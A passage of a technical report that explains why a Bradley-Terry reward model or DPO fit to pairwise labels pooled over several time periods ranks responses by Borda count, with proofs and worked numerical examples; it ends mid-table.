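# Labeling time as hidden context: how one preference model combines periods by Borda count

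## Pairwise labels, the Bradley-Terry model and the missing date

A preference model is a statistical model that gives each option a score and uses the scores to predict which of two options people will choose. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training chatbots, the options are possible responses to a prompt, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce responses with high scores. On public leaderboards, the options are language models, and the scores rank them. In both cases, the scores come from comparisons that people made over weeks or months, but the data given to the preference model usually don't include the dates. If people's choices changed during that time, a preference model with one score per option has to merge the earlier and later choices into a single ranking. The mathematics of the fit determines how it merges them, and few developers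 choose this deliberately.

### From a label to a reward model

A pairwise label records one choice: a person looked at two options and marked the better one. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, described the usual procedure for the case of summaries of Reddit posts. They sampled summaries of each post from several sources, sent pairs of them to hired labelers, and asked which summary was better. On these labels they trained a reward model, which is the common name for a preference model that serves as a training signal. Theirs was a language model with an extra output layer that returned a single number, r(x, y), for a post x and a summary y. For every label the training procedure computed the loss

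−log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)),

and adjusted the network to make the average loss small. A winner that scores 2 points above the loser costs 0.13, and a winner that scores 2 points below it costs 2.13, so the network learns to put winners on top. Finally they trained the summarizer to earn high rewards, and the cycle of sampling, labeling and training could start again.

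The preference model takes the post and the summary as inputs. Suppose that in March one labeler preferred the first of two summaries, and in September another labeler preferred the second. The loss treats the two labels as contradictory examples and weights them equally.

Labels for one model are collected over months because a reward model is reliable only for responses like those in its training data, and an improving chatbot soon produces different ones. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) at Meta reported collecting about 1.4 million comparisons in fourteen weekly batches, with new labels for the latest version of the chatbot before each round of training. They also kept older public datasets, including the summary comparisons of 2020, so some of the labels used for a 2023 reward model were about three years old. Stiennon and colleagues likewise retrained on everything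 they had collected. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gathered labels in three tranches and updated their models roughly every week during the last.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The loss above comes from a much older model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalized it in 1952, according to the survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. It gives each option a a utility u(a) and sets

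P(a beats b) = σ(u(a) − u(b)).

If u(A) = 2 and u(B) = 1, the difference is 1 and A should win 73% of its comparisons with B. Utilities of 12 and 11 would give the same 73% because only the difference matters, so the data can determine the utilities only up to an added constant. Among three options, the win rates for two pairs also determine the third. If u(C) = 0, B should beat C 73% of the time, and A must then beat C 88% of the time, because the two differences add up to 2.

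In practice, the utilities have to be estimated from the recorded wins. Maximum-likelihood fitting picks the scores that make the recorded labels most probable, which also minimizes the average loss. With two options, if A won 75 of 100 comparisons, the best score difference is log(75/25), about 1.1, and the fitted model reproduces the 75% exactly. With three options, the model generally can't reproduce every win rate. Suppose A beat B, B beat C and A beat C, each in 75% of an equal number of comparisons. The model has only two free score differences to fit three win rates, and the best fit gives 68% for A against B, 68% for B against C and 82% for A against C. Adding options makes the number of win rates grow faster than the number of free differences. There are n(n − 1)/2 separate win rates for n options, as Fang and colleagues note, but the model has only n − 1 free differences to describe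 them.

Finite best-fitting scores do not always exist. If an option won every comparison, raising its score would always make its record more probable, so no finite score would fit best. Finite best-fitting scores exist only if, however the options are split into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. A small penalty on large scores solves this problem, and theoretical work often includes one. Such work also tends to assume that each option's score can take any value, regardless of the others. A neural network uses the same weights to score many prompts and responses, which constrains the scores it can produce, so exact results about the fit are only approximate for a reward model.

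### Hidden context, and the date as part of it

One utility per option leaves no room for a change of mind. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, made room for it by writing utility as u(a, z). Here z stands for anything that affects the label but does not reach the model as input, and they call it hidden context. Once z is fixed, the outcome of a comparison is fixed too: a beats b if u(a, z) is larger than u(b, z), loses if it is smaller, and gets half a win if the two are equal. But z varies from label to label. What the data show is the average outcome over all the values that z took:

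p(a, b) = the share of z for which u(a, z) > u(b, z), plus half the share for which they are equal.

Their opening example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. Income is the hidden context, and training on the averaged labels leads the chatbot to leave the grants out. Their paper also uses the date to illustrate what they call partial observability, where the labeler has information that the AI system lacks. They suppose that preferences depend on the day of the week or the month of the year, but that the model does not account for when the comparisons were made.

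There is an apparent mismatch here. In the Bradley-Terry model a comparison is a matter of chance, while in this definition nothing is left to chance once z is known. The way out is to count the chance itself as hidden context. Let z have two parts. The first is the period t, a stretch of labeling time within which preferences are treated as fixed. The second is a momentary disturbance ε(a) in the labeler's judgment of each option, from a skipped line, say, or a passing mood. Then

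u(a, z) = u_t(a) + ε(a),

and in period t option a beats b whenever its lead in utility, u_t(a) − u_t(b), is larger than ε(b) − ε(a). What remains is the shape of the noise. If the disturbances are independent and each follows the standard Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve, then the difference between two of them falls below any number d with probability σ(d). The chance that a beats b in period t is therefore σ(u_t(a) − u_t(b)). Each period follows a Bradley-Terry model of its own, with its own utilities, and the general definition still holds. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves use normally distributed noise to represent inconsistent labelers, which gives the closely related Thurstone-Mosteller model.

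In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) use the same kind of dated utility, a reward r(x, a, t) for prompt x, response a and time step t, with a Bradley-Terry model at each step. They point out that standard training methods assume constant preferences, so any real change looks like noise in the labels.

### The pooled win rate

Without the dates, the periods run together. Let w_t be the label share of period t, the fraction of all labels that were collected in it. The pooled win rate of a over b, which is how often a beats b when all labels count together, is then

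p(a, b) = Σ_t w_t · σ(u_t(a) − u_t(b)).

Suppose 70% of the labels come from spring, when A beats B 80% of the time, and 30% come from autumn, when A beats B 30% of the time. A's pooled win rate is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65. Fang and colleagues give the same formula for a mixture of hidden groups, each with its own utilities. Here the groups are periods.

Each period is weighted by its number of labels, so a month in which the developer hired extra labelers counts for more than a quiet one, regardless of how long either set of preferences lasted. Pooling also averages win rates, not utilities. If A leads B by 3 points of utility in one half of the labels and trails by 1 in the other half, the win rates are 95% and 27% and the pooled rate is 61%. A constant lead of 1 point, the average of the two, would have produced 73%. Opposite preferences can also cancel. If labelers favor A over B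 by 90 to 10 in one period and B over A by 90 to 10 in a second period with equally many labels, the pooled win rate is 50%, the same as if nobody had ever had a preference between them.

The formula uses the same weights for every pair, which is right only under even sampling, where every pair of options is equally likely to be compared in every period. If labelers compared A with B mostly in spring and A with C mostly in autumn, A's record against B would reflect spring tastes and its record against C would reflect autumn tastes. The weekly batches described above do not strictly meet this condition, because later batches contain responses from chatbots that did not exist when the earlier ones were labeled.

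### The Borda count

The Borda count is a voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns one point from a voter for every rival ranked below it. For example, suppose three of five voters rank A first, B second and C last, and the other two rank B first, C second and A last.

| Candidate | Points from the three | Points from the two | Total | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
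| A | 6 | 0 | 6 | 60% |
| B | 3 | 4 | 7 | 70% |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 | 20% |

B wins, although a majority of the voters put A first. The last column shows the same result as an average of head-to-head wins. A beats B on three ballots of five and beats C on three of five, an average of 60%. B beats A on only two ballots but beats C on all five, an average of 70%. Dividing each total by 10, the highest possible, gives the same percentages.

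For pairwise labels, an option's Borda count is its average win rate against the other options. The pooled win rates are enough to calculate it, so no one has to submit a full ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues define the count with a slightly different divisor, which changes the values but not the order of the options. They proved that, with unlimited labels and pairs chosen uniformly at random, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by this count. The table becomes a case of hidden time if we replace the three voters with a period that holds 60% of the labels and the two voters with a period that holds 40%, and ignore the noise within each period.

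Average win rates always give a ranking, possibly with ties, even when the majority labels form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

### Three things that can change with the date

So far the period has stood for whatever differs between one stretch of labeling and another. At least three different things can.

The same people's preferences can change over time. Son and colleagues mention new information and social influence as causes, and a labeler who has read a thousand chatbot answers may well tire of a style they liked at first. But such changes don't happen everywhere. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that in votes on unchanged models on the comparison site Chatbot Arena, people rejected both answers more and more often, while their choices between the two showed no trend in 2024.

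The group of labelers can also change. Bai and colleagues did not keep a fixed pool of crowdworkers. Stiennon and colleagues wrote of "labeler drift" caused by new hires and by existing labelers gaining practice. Only new hires change who is labeling, but the two causes are hard to separate in a real project.

Finally, the question put to labelers can change. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI revised their labeling instructions during the project described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), partly because they came to understand better what they wanted to measure. They told labelers to put helpfulness first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. This switch separated training labels from test labels, so it did not mix two standards within the training set, as it would have if it had come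 halfway through collecting the training data.

Suppose A's win rate over B falls from 70% in the first half of the labels to 50% in the second. Every labeler's taste may have shifted by that much. Or tastes may have stayed the same while the mix of labelers changed: one group picks A 80% of the time, another picks it 30% of the time, and the first group's share of the labels fell from four fifths to two fifths. Or the instructions may have changed at the halfway mark, and the same people, with the same tastes, pick A 70% of the time when asked for the more helpful response and 50% of the time when asked for the safer one. The pooled win rate is 60% in each case. If the pooled win rates for the other pairs also match, the fitted scores are the same in all three cases, and only records of who labeled what, when and under which instructions could distinguish them.

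## Why one fit to pooled labels ranks options by Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.1 that a Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by Borda count. The proof uses two facts. At the best fit, an option's total predicted wins equal its actual wins. And if all options face the same opponents equally often, an option with a higher fitted score also has more predicted wins in total.

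### From win totals to scores

Write s(a) for the fitted score of option a, and p(a, b) for the pooled win rate of a over b, as before. Under even sampling every pair carries the same weight in the average loss, and the pair a, b contributes

−p(a, b) · log σ(d) − (1 − p(a, b)) · log(1 − σ(d)), where d = s(a) − s(b).

Suppose we raise s(a) a little. The slope of log σ(d) is 1 − σ(d), and the slope of log(1 − σ(d)) is −σ(d), so the contribution changes at the rate

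−p(a, b) · (1 − σ(d)) + (1 − p(a, b)) · σ(d) = σ(d) − p(a, b).

As s(a) rises, the average loss on a pair changes at a rate equal to a's predicted win rate minus its observed one. If the model predicts that a beats b 70% of the time and the labels show 60%, the rate is +0.1, so raising s(a) makes the fit to this pair worse.

The score s(a) appears in every pair that contains a, so the rates for all those pairs add up. At the lowest possible loss no small change in any score helps, and the sum must be zero for every option:

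Σ_c σ(s(a) − s(c)) = Σ_c p(a, c), where c runs over the other options.

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for a if it meets each rival once. The right side is a's win total, the sum of its pooled win rates, which equals its Borda count times n − 1 for n options. The prediction for a single pair can be far off, as long as each option's errors cancel across its rivals. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), so scores that satisfy these equations minimize it.

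It remains to show that the scores and the win totals run in the same order. Define

F(x) = Σ_c σ(x − s(c)), where c now runs over all n options.

If we insert a's own score for x, the term for a against itself is σ(0) = 1/2, so F(s(a)) is a's predicted win total plus one half. Because sampling is even, F is the same function for every option, and it rises with x because each of its terms does. A higher score therefore goes with a higher predicted total, and the predicted totals equal the observed ones. So s(a) is larger than s(b) exactly when a has the larger win total, which proves the theorem. If one option were compared mostly with weak rivals and another mostly with strong ones, each would have its own F and the conclusion would fail.

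Siththaranjan and colleagues argue by contradiction instead. They assume that a has the higher Borda count but not the higher score, and find that the equations for a and b can't both hold. The inequality signs in the last line of the argument, in their appendix, point the wrong way, but the argument is sound once the signs are reversed.

Neither step assumes that the pooled labels follow a Bradley-Terry model. Both steps hold for any win rates where p(a, b) and p(b, a) add up to 1. This matters for labels from several periods, because a mixture of Bradley-Terry models is usually not a Bradley-Terry model. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that some mixtures have win rates that no single set of scores can reproduce. By the theorem, the fit still ranks by Borda count on such data.

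### A worked example

The five-voter election in the previous section can be restated with labels. The three voters become an early period that supplies 60% of the labels, when labelers rank A over B over C. The other two voters become a late period that supplies the remaining 40%, when labelers rank B over C over A. Within each period, labelers always choose the higher-ranked option. The numbers are invented, and the solution was calculated for this report.

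| Pair | Early labels | Late labels | Pooled win rate | Rate predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 100% | 0% | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 100% | 0% | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% |

A's win total is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, B's is 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4, and C's is 0.4 + 0 = 0.4. To find the scores, set s(A) to zero, which is allowed because only differences matter. Two equations are then enough:

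σ(−s(B)) + σ(−s(C)) = 1.2 and σ(s(B)) + σ(s(B) − s(C)) = 1.4.

The solution is s(B) ≈ 0.305 and s(C) ≈ −1.241. Its predicted wins match the observed totals for all three options: 0.424 + 0.776 = 1.200 for A, 0.576 + 0.824 = 1.400 for B, and 0.224 + 0.176 = 0.400 for C.

B gets the highest score, about 0.31 above A's, and it also won the election. The fitted model therefore predicts that B will win most comparisons with A, although A won 60% of them in the data. B leads because of its record against C. If we remove C and fit only the comparisons between A and B, A's score is higher than B's by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

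The fit's predicted win rates for A over B, B over C, and C over A are each 18 points too low (for C over A, 22% against 40% in the labels). These errors cancel for each option. A's predicted win rate, for example, is 18 points too low against B and 18 points too high against C. With three options, only a circular pattern of equal errors can cancel in this way. The fit has removed a circular component from the win rates because no set of scores can represent one.

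If the other two win rates stay the same, B ranks ahead of A as long as it beats C in more than 80% of the pooled labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a similar case in one of their proofs, where A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. The win totals are 1.2 for A and 1.3 for B, so B ranks first even though A beats both alternatives head-to-head and has the higher mean utility.

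### Label share as voting weight

The pooled win rate is an average of the periods' win rates, weighted by label share, and the Borda count is an average of pooled win rates. We can take the two averages in either order. If p_t(a, b) is the win rate of a over b in period t, then

Borda(a) = (1/(n − 1)) · Σ_b Σ_t w_t · p_t(a, b) = Σ_t w_t · Borda_t(a),

where Borda_t(a) is the Borda count that a would have if only the labels of period t existed. In the example, the early Borda counts are 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C, and the late ones are 0, 1 and 0.5. B's pooled count is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7, A's is 0.6 and C's is 0.2.

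Periods thus act like blocs of voters, each sized by its number of labels. The result would be the same if the two periods had come in the opposite order, or if the developer cared only about what people want now. But if 70% of the labels came from the early period, A's win total would be 1.4 and B's 1.3, so A would come first. A beats B whenever the early period supplies more than two thirds of the labels. A developer can therefore change the winner by keeping the early labelers on for a few more weeks, even if nobody's taste changes.

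The theorem requires every pair to have the same number of labels in the pooled data. The split by period also requires the share of labels from each period to be the same for every pair, since otherwise a period would have no single weight w_t.

A period's influence depends on how decisive its labels are as well as on its share of the labels. If every win rate in a period were 50%, the period would add the same amount to each option's Borda count and leave the order unchanged. Suppose the early labelers in the 60/40 example are noisy, so that their preferred option in each pair wins only 60% of the time. Their Borda counts for A, B and C are then 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, which are close together. The pooled counts become 0.36, 0.70 and 0.44, so A is now last, although 60% of the labels still come from people who like it best.

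Noise can also change which response ranks first, even when it affects all periods equally. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups of labelers, which we can read as two periods with equal label shares. The utilities of three responses X, Y and Z are 6, 1 and 4 in one period and 3, 9 and 4 in the other. With standard Bradley-Terry noise, X has a Borda count of 0.54 and Y 0.51. If the labelers become noisier, so that a 2-point lead in utility has the effect that a 1-point lead had before, X drops to 0.52 and Y rises to 0.53, so Y ranks first even though the utilities are the same.

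### The same result for tournaments

Statisticians knew the link between scores and win totals from sport long before anyone trained a chatbot. In a round-robin tournament each player meets every other player equally often, which is even sampling by design. Hunter, in 2004, wrote the logarithm of the Bradley-Terry likelihood as a sum over pairs of

w_ij · ln γ_i − w_ij · ln(γ_i + γ_j),

where w_ij is the number of times that i beat j, and γ_i is a positive strength, the exponential of i's score. If we collect the terms with ln γ_i, they add up to i's total wins times ln γ_i. Every other term depends only on how often two players met. So once the schedule is fixed, the results affect the scores only through the win totals.

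Statisticians call the win totals a sufficient statistic for this reason. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces a converse to Bühlmann and Huber, who in 1963 derived the Bradley-Terry model from the requirement that win totals be sufficient. They considered three games in which K beat L, L beat M and M beat K. If all three results are reversed, each player still has one win, so the fitted scores don't change.

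In a 1983 article, Stephen Goddard criticized ranking by wins and proposed a different method. *Rankings from Round-Robin Tournaments*, a note in *Management Science*, argued in reply that Goddard's criterion for a fair ranking failed under his own objections. It also described a general class of models of competition that lead to ranking by number of wins.

The theorem of Siththaranjan and colleagues assumes unlimited labels, but these results show that if each pair has the same number of labels, even just ten, the fit ranks options exactly by their recorded wins. Unlimited labels rule out luck in how often each pair is labeled and in which option wins, since with randomly drawn pairs both even out only in the long run. *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data* (Rajkumar and Agarwal, 2014) examines the conditions under which various ranking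 algorithms converge to an optimal ranking as labels accumulate. Siththaranjan and colleagues credit Rajkumar and Agarwal with similar results on preference learning and Borda count, though without hidden context.

One experiment suggests that the choice between fitting and counting rarely matters with limited data either. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) ran a Bradley-Terry fit, a plain count of wins and a third algorithm, Rank Centrality, on the same sampled tournaments of size 50. All three were almost equally accurate at every level of comparison quality. This result is consistent with the algebra, but equally accurate rankings can still differ, and the experiment did not involve changing preferences.

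### How far the agreement goes

By the theorem, the fitted scores and the Borda counts rank the options in the same order, but the gaps between options can differ a great deal. With two options, raising the winner's win rate from 90% to 99% adds only 0.09 to its Borda count but more than doubles its lead in score, from 2.2 to 4.6. The gaps in score matter in RLHF because training usually weighs the reward against a penalty for moving away from the original chatbot, and a larger lead justifies moving further.

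A small penalty on large scores doesn't disturb the order. If the penalty grows with the square of each score, the equation for each option becomes

λ · s(a) + (predicted win total of a) = (observed win total of a),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The left side still rises with s(a), and it is still the same function for every option, so the proof goes through. The scores shrink toward zero and the predicted totals no longer match exactly, but B stays above A and A above C however large λ is.

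However, the penalty must treat all options alike. If it pulled each option's score toward its score from an earlier fit, the function on the left would differ between options, and an option that scored high in the earlier fit could rank above one with more wins.

Real reward models most plainly violate the assumption that each option has a free score. A neural network's scores share weights, so training can't balance the wins of every option separately. As an extreme case, suppose A, B and C are answers of 300, 200 and 100 words, and the model can only add a fixed number of points per 100 words. B is the Borda winner, but it can never come first because its score always lies between the other two. The best fit to the 60/40 labels gives about 0.58 points per 100 words and ranks A first, B second and C third. A large language model is far more flexible than this, but how closely it follows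 the Borda count has to be measured case by case.

Siththaranjan and colleagues made one such measurement on artificial data. Their options were the numbers from 0 to 1, and the hidden context was a coin flip, which could also stand for two periods with equal label shares. Options below 0.8 had a utility equal to their number in both periods. Options from 0.8 upward had a utility of twice their number in one period and zero in the other. A short calculation shows that the Borda count rises steadily to 0.90 just below the boundary and then drops to 0.45, because the options above it lose to almost everything half the time. The fitted utilities followed the Borda count closely. This is good evidence that the fit tracks the Borda count in a smooth, one-dimensional problem, but weaker evidence that it does so for prompts and responses in ordinary language.

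### Direct preference optimization

Many developers skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chatbot on the pairwise labels themselves, and Shirali and colleagues showed that the Borda count returns there. Let π(y) be the probability that the trained chatbot gives response y to some prompt, and π_ref(y) the probability that it did so before this training. DPO treats

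β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

as the score of y and minimizes the same loss as a reward model would. The constant β controls how firmly training holds the chatbot to its earlier behavior. By their Proposition 4.2, with enough labels, the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) ranks responses by Borda count.

The proof uses the same argument as above. At the best fit, predicted and observed wins are equal for every response, and predicted wins increase with the ratio. Shirali and colleagues allow some responses to appear in the data more often than others, as long as each label compares two independent draws from the same source. The Borda count then weights each rival by how often it appears. Their hidden context is the type of user who gave the label, but the proof uses only the average over types, so an average over periods can replace it. They know of no general formula for the scores, so for DPO, too, the result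 covers only the order of the responses.

*Aggregation*, a textbook chapter from Stanford, goes further, stating that DPO raises the probability of responses in proportion to their Borda scores. The 60/40 example contradicts this. Suppose the chatbot gave A, B and C equally often before training. With β = 1, DPO would make it give B 51% of the time, A 38% and C 11%. With β = 0.1, it would give B about 95% of the time. The Borda counts are the same in both cases, at 0.7 for B, 0.6 for A and 0.2 for C. The chapter also says that DPO corresponds to no clean voting rule if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong for the data. That is too pessimistic about the order of the options, since the proof holds for any win rates, including those that no Bradley-Terry model can produce.

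The ranking applies to the ratio of each response's probability after training to its probability before, so the Borda winner may not be the most frequent response. If the chatbot had started with 60% for A, 30% for B and 10% for C, training with β = 1 would change these to 58%, 39% and 3%. B, the Borda winner, would gain the most, but users would still see A most often.

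## Whether early favorites, late favorites or compromises come out on top

The order of the periods doesn't affect the pooled Borda count, so the fitted model doesn't inherently favor old or new preferences. An option's score depends on how often it wins comparisons and hardly at all on how strongly labelers prefer it. An option that labelers love in one period can therefore lose to one they moderately like in another, and sometimes both lose to an option that is never anyone's first choice.

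### An early favorite against a late one

Suppose labelers compare three options under even sampling, and their choices within each period follow a Bradley-Terry model. In this invented example, the early utilities are 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C, and the late utilities are 4 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C. C is the early favorite, A is the late favorite, and B comes second both times. The late preferences are also stronger, because A leads C by 4 points in the late period, while C leads A by only 2 in the early period.

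| | Early period | Late period |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | σ(−1) = 27% | σ(2) = 88% |
| A over C | σ(−2) = 12% | σ(4) = 98% |
| B over C | σ(−1) = 27% | σ(2) = 88% |
| Win total of A | 0.388 | 1.863 |
| Win total of B | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Win total of C | 1.612 | 0.137 |

If w is the early period's label share, the pooled win totals are

A: 0.388w + 1.863(1 − w),
B: 1,
C: 1.612w + 0.137(1 − w).

As w grows, A's total falls and C's rises, and both pass through 1 at w = 0.585. The fit therefore ranks A first when the early period supplies less than 58.5% of the labels, and C first when it supplies more. B stays in the middle because its wins over one rival exactly offset its losses to the other.

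The mean utilities are 4(1 − w) for A, 2 − w for B and 2w for C. All three are equal at an early share of w = 2/3 (66.7%), and A has the highest mean utility below that. Between 58.5% and 66.7%, the Borda ranking is the exact reverse of the mean-utility ranking. With 60% early labels, the mean utilities are 1.6 for A, 1.4 for B and 1.2 for C, but the Borda counts are 48.9%, 50.0% and 51.1%. The pooled majorities also form a cycle at this share. The fitted scores are nearly equal, with C only about 0.06 above A, although labelers had clear preferences in both periods.

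Both thresholds are the early share at which A and C tie, which equals A's late lead divided by the sum of A's late lead and C's early lead. In utility, A's late lead is 4 and C's early lead is 2, so the threshold is 4/6, or 66.7%. In win totals, the leads are 1.726 and 1.224, so the threshold is 1.726/2.950, or 58.5%. The late preference is twice as strong as the early one in utility but only 1.4 times as strong in win totals.

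### Why a strong preference adds little

Siththaranjan and colleagues explain this compression in Proposition 3.5. For any fixed value of the hidden context, the options' utilities have some distribution, and each option has a percentile in it. An option's Borda count is the average of its percentiles over the hidden context. With Bradley-Terry noise in each period, we can write this as

Borda(a) = Σ_t w_t · G_t(u_t(a)), where G_t(x) = (1/n) · Σ_c σ(x − u_t(c)),

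and c runs over all n options, including a itself. (This is their version of the count, in which an option also gets half a win against itself.) Mean utility has the same form, except that x itself takes the place of G_t(x). The curve G_t rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape. It is steep where the options' utilities lie and almost flat far above or below them.

A utility lead of 2 points raises the win rate from 50% to 88%, and another 2 points raise it only to 98%, so any further lead adds almost nothing. If A's late utility were a million instead of 4, its late win total would rise only from 1.863 to 2. With an early share above 60.6%, C would rank first however strongly the late labelers preferred A.

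The same flattening helps options that labelers strongly dislike. Suppose the early share is 70% and C's late utility is −6 instead of 0. C now has the lowest mean utility, −0.4, against 1.2 for A and 1.3 for B. But C was already losing nearly all its late comparisons, so the extra dislike barely lowers its win rate, and the fit still ranks it first.

The fit's ranking can diverge further from the mean-utility ranking when labelers are more consistent. Doubling all the utilities in the example would make labels more predictable and put the fit's switch from A to C at an early share of 53.2%, while halving them would put it at 63.4%. With no noise, every win counts the same and the switch comes at 50%. With very faint preferences, the relevant part of the curve is almost straight and the switch approaches 66.7%, the share at which mean utility switches.

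Siththaranjan and colleagues don't treat this flattening as purely a defect. In their college example, the Borda count gives too little weight to low-income students, who have a great deal at stake. But they also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. For periods, the flattening limits the influence of a short craze, but it equally limits that of a short period in which one response was far more useful than the others.

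### When a compromise wins

B never came first in the example because its utilities lay exactly halfway between its rivals' in both periods. If B's late utility is 2.5 instead of 2, B is still second in both periods, but the fit ranks it first for any early share between 53.1% and 62.3%. B has the highest mean utility for early shares between 60% and 71.4%, so the two ranges overlap only slightly. At an early share of 55%, B has the highest Borda count, at 52.4% against 51.2% for A, but A has the higher mean utility, at 1.80 against about 1.68.

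Shirali and colleagues give an example with three groups of users of equal size, which we can read as three periods with equal shares of the labels. The options are short, medium and long summaries.

| Summary | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Mean utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50.3% |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |

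The medium summary has the lowest mean utility but the highest Borda count. Nobody strongly favors it, though it is the mild favorite in the third period. In two of the three periods, it leads the long summary by 1 point and so beats it 73% of the time, which just outweighs its heavy loss in the other period. The margin is only half a percentage point, but without noise it would be much wider, at 67% against 42%.

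However, the Borda count doesn't always favor a compromise. If we leave out the third period, the medium summary has a Borda count of 39% and comes last. The Borda count favors an option that wins often but narrowly and loses rarely but heavily. Compromises often fit this pattern, but so can an option that labelers mildly prefer most of the time and detest the rest of the time.

In real survey data, Shirali and colleagues also found an option that won without being any group's first choice. The Pew Research Center had asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. Shirali and colleagues treated the answers as options and estimated their utilities for Republicans, Democrats and people with no party leaning. "Not too likely" had the highest Borda count, although it was each group's second or third choice. "Not at all likely" had the highest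 mean utility. The respondents did not compare answers in pairs, so the result depends on a model of their choices. It still suggests that such a ranking can occur without carefully invented utilities.

### When majorities and mean utility agree

Proposition 3.3 of Siththaranjan and colleagues shows that the fit can depart from mean utility even when most labels don't. Section 2 gave the win rates from its proof, and the utilities behind them can be read as three periods. Here the options are P, Q and R, and labelers always pick the option with the higher utility.

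| Option | First 60% of labels | Next 30% | Last 10% | Mean utility | Win total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| Q | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| R | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

P has more than twice the mean utility of Q, and in every pair the majority picks the option with the higher mean utility. Q still ranks first because it beats R in 90% of the labels, and a label counts the same whether it reflects Q's 1-point lead over R or P's 7-point lead over Q.

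The case relies on labelers who never make mistakes. With standard Bradley-Terry noise in each period, Q would beat R in only 68% of the labels, and P would come first with a win total of 1.29 against Q's 1.04. If the utilities were three times as large, Q would lead again. The proposition shows that the fit need not follow the majorities and mean utility even when they agree, but it may well follow them when labels are noisy and leads are small.

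### When the fit follows mean utility, and why trends interfere

Theorem 3.2 of Siththaranjan and colleagues gives conditions under which the fit always ranks options in the same order as mean utility. Let ε(a) now be the total deviation of option a's utility from its mean, including the effect of the period and the momentary noise. The theorem requires these deviations to be independent across options and to have the same distribution for every option. The difference between two deviations must also be as likely to be negative as positive, and must have a positive probability of falling within any distance of zero, however small, on either side. Normal and uniform distributions both qualify.

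The proof compares two options a and b, where a has the higher mean utility. Option a beats b more than half the time, because its mean is higher and the difference in noise is centered on zero. Against any third option c, a wins at least as often as b does, because a has the higher mean and both comparisons have the same kind of noise. So a has the higher Borda count and, by the theorem in section 2, the higher fitted score.

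Changes over time can satisfy this condition if they are unrelated across options, as when labelers' liking for each response drifts up and down from week to week for its own reasons. With only two periods, however, no real change of taste can satisfy it. Every option then has just one early deviation and one late deviation, so A's deviation carries information about the period and therefore about B's deviation. Momentary noise blurs this connection but doesn't remove it. (If every utility rises by the same amount, the condition fails too, but harmlessly, because only differences affect the labels.)

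A trend such as a growing taste for short answers is a clear violation, since it raises all short answers together and lowers all long ones. Suppose two periods have equal label shares. One short answer has a utility of 1 and another a utility of 0 in both periods, while a long answer has a utility of 5.5 early and −2.5 late. The long answer has the highest mean utility, at 1.5. But the better short answer beats the weaker one 73% of the time in both periods, because the trend affects both equally. The long answer leads the weaker short answer by more on average, 1.5 points instead of 1, but beats it only 54% of the time, because it nearly always wins early and rarely wins late. The Borda counts are 61% for the better short answer, 52% for the long one and 37% for the weaker short one.

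When similar options rise and fall together, a small mean lead between two of them produces lopsided labels, while a larger mean lead over a different kind of option leaves the pooled win rate close to 50%. This couldn't happen under the theorem's condition, where the same mean lead produces the same win rate for every pair of options.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 language models, provides evidence of such a pattern. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, but their results against shared opponents implied only 60.3%. Across the data, votes between versions of the same model were as lopsided as a Bradley-Terry model would predict for a score difference 1.37 times as large. The factor was 1.26 for different sizes of the same generation and 1.12 for other models from the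 same lab.

In a separate experiment with language models as judges, Bakshi and colleagues found that related models tended to do well or badly on the same prompts, much more than unrelated models did. The hidden context there is the prompt rather than time, so the result doesn't show whether related models also rise and fall together over time. The votes can't show whether voters disagree about traits that related models share or see small differences more clearly when answers are similar. The practical effect on the leaderboard was small. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, and correcting for relatedness moved no model by more than three places.

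### How near-copies change the winner

An option's Borda count is an average over its rivals, so it depends on which rivals are present. We can return to the first example, with 60% early labels and B's late utility back at 2, and add two copies of one option. Each copy has the same utilities as the original and wins half of its comparisons with the original.

| Options present | Borda count of A | Borda count of B | Borda count of C | First |
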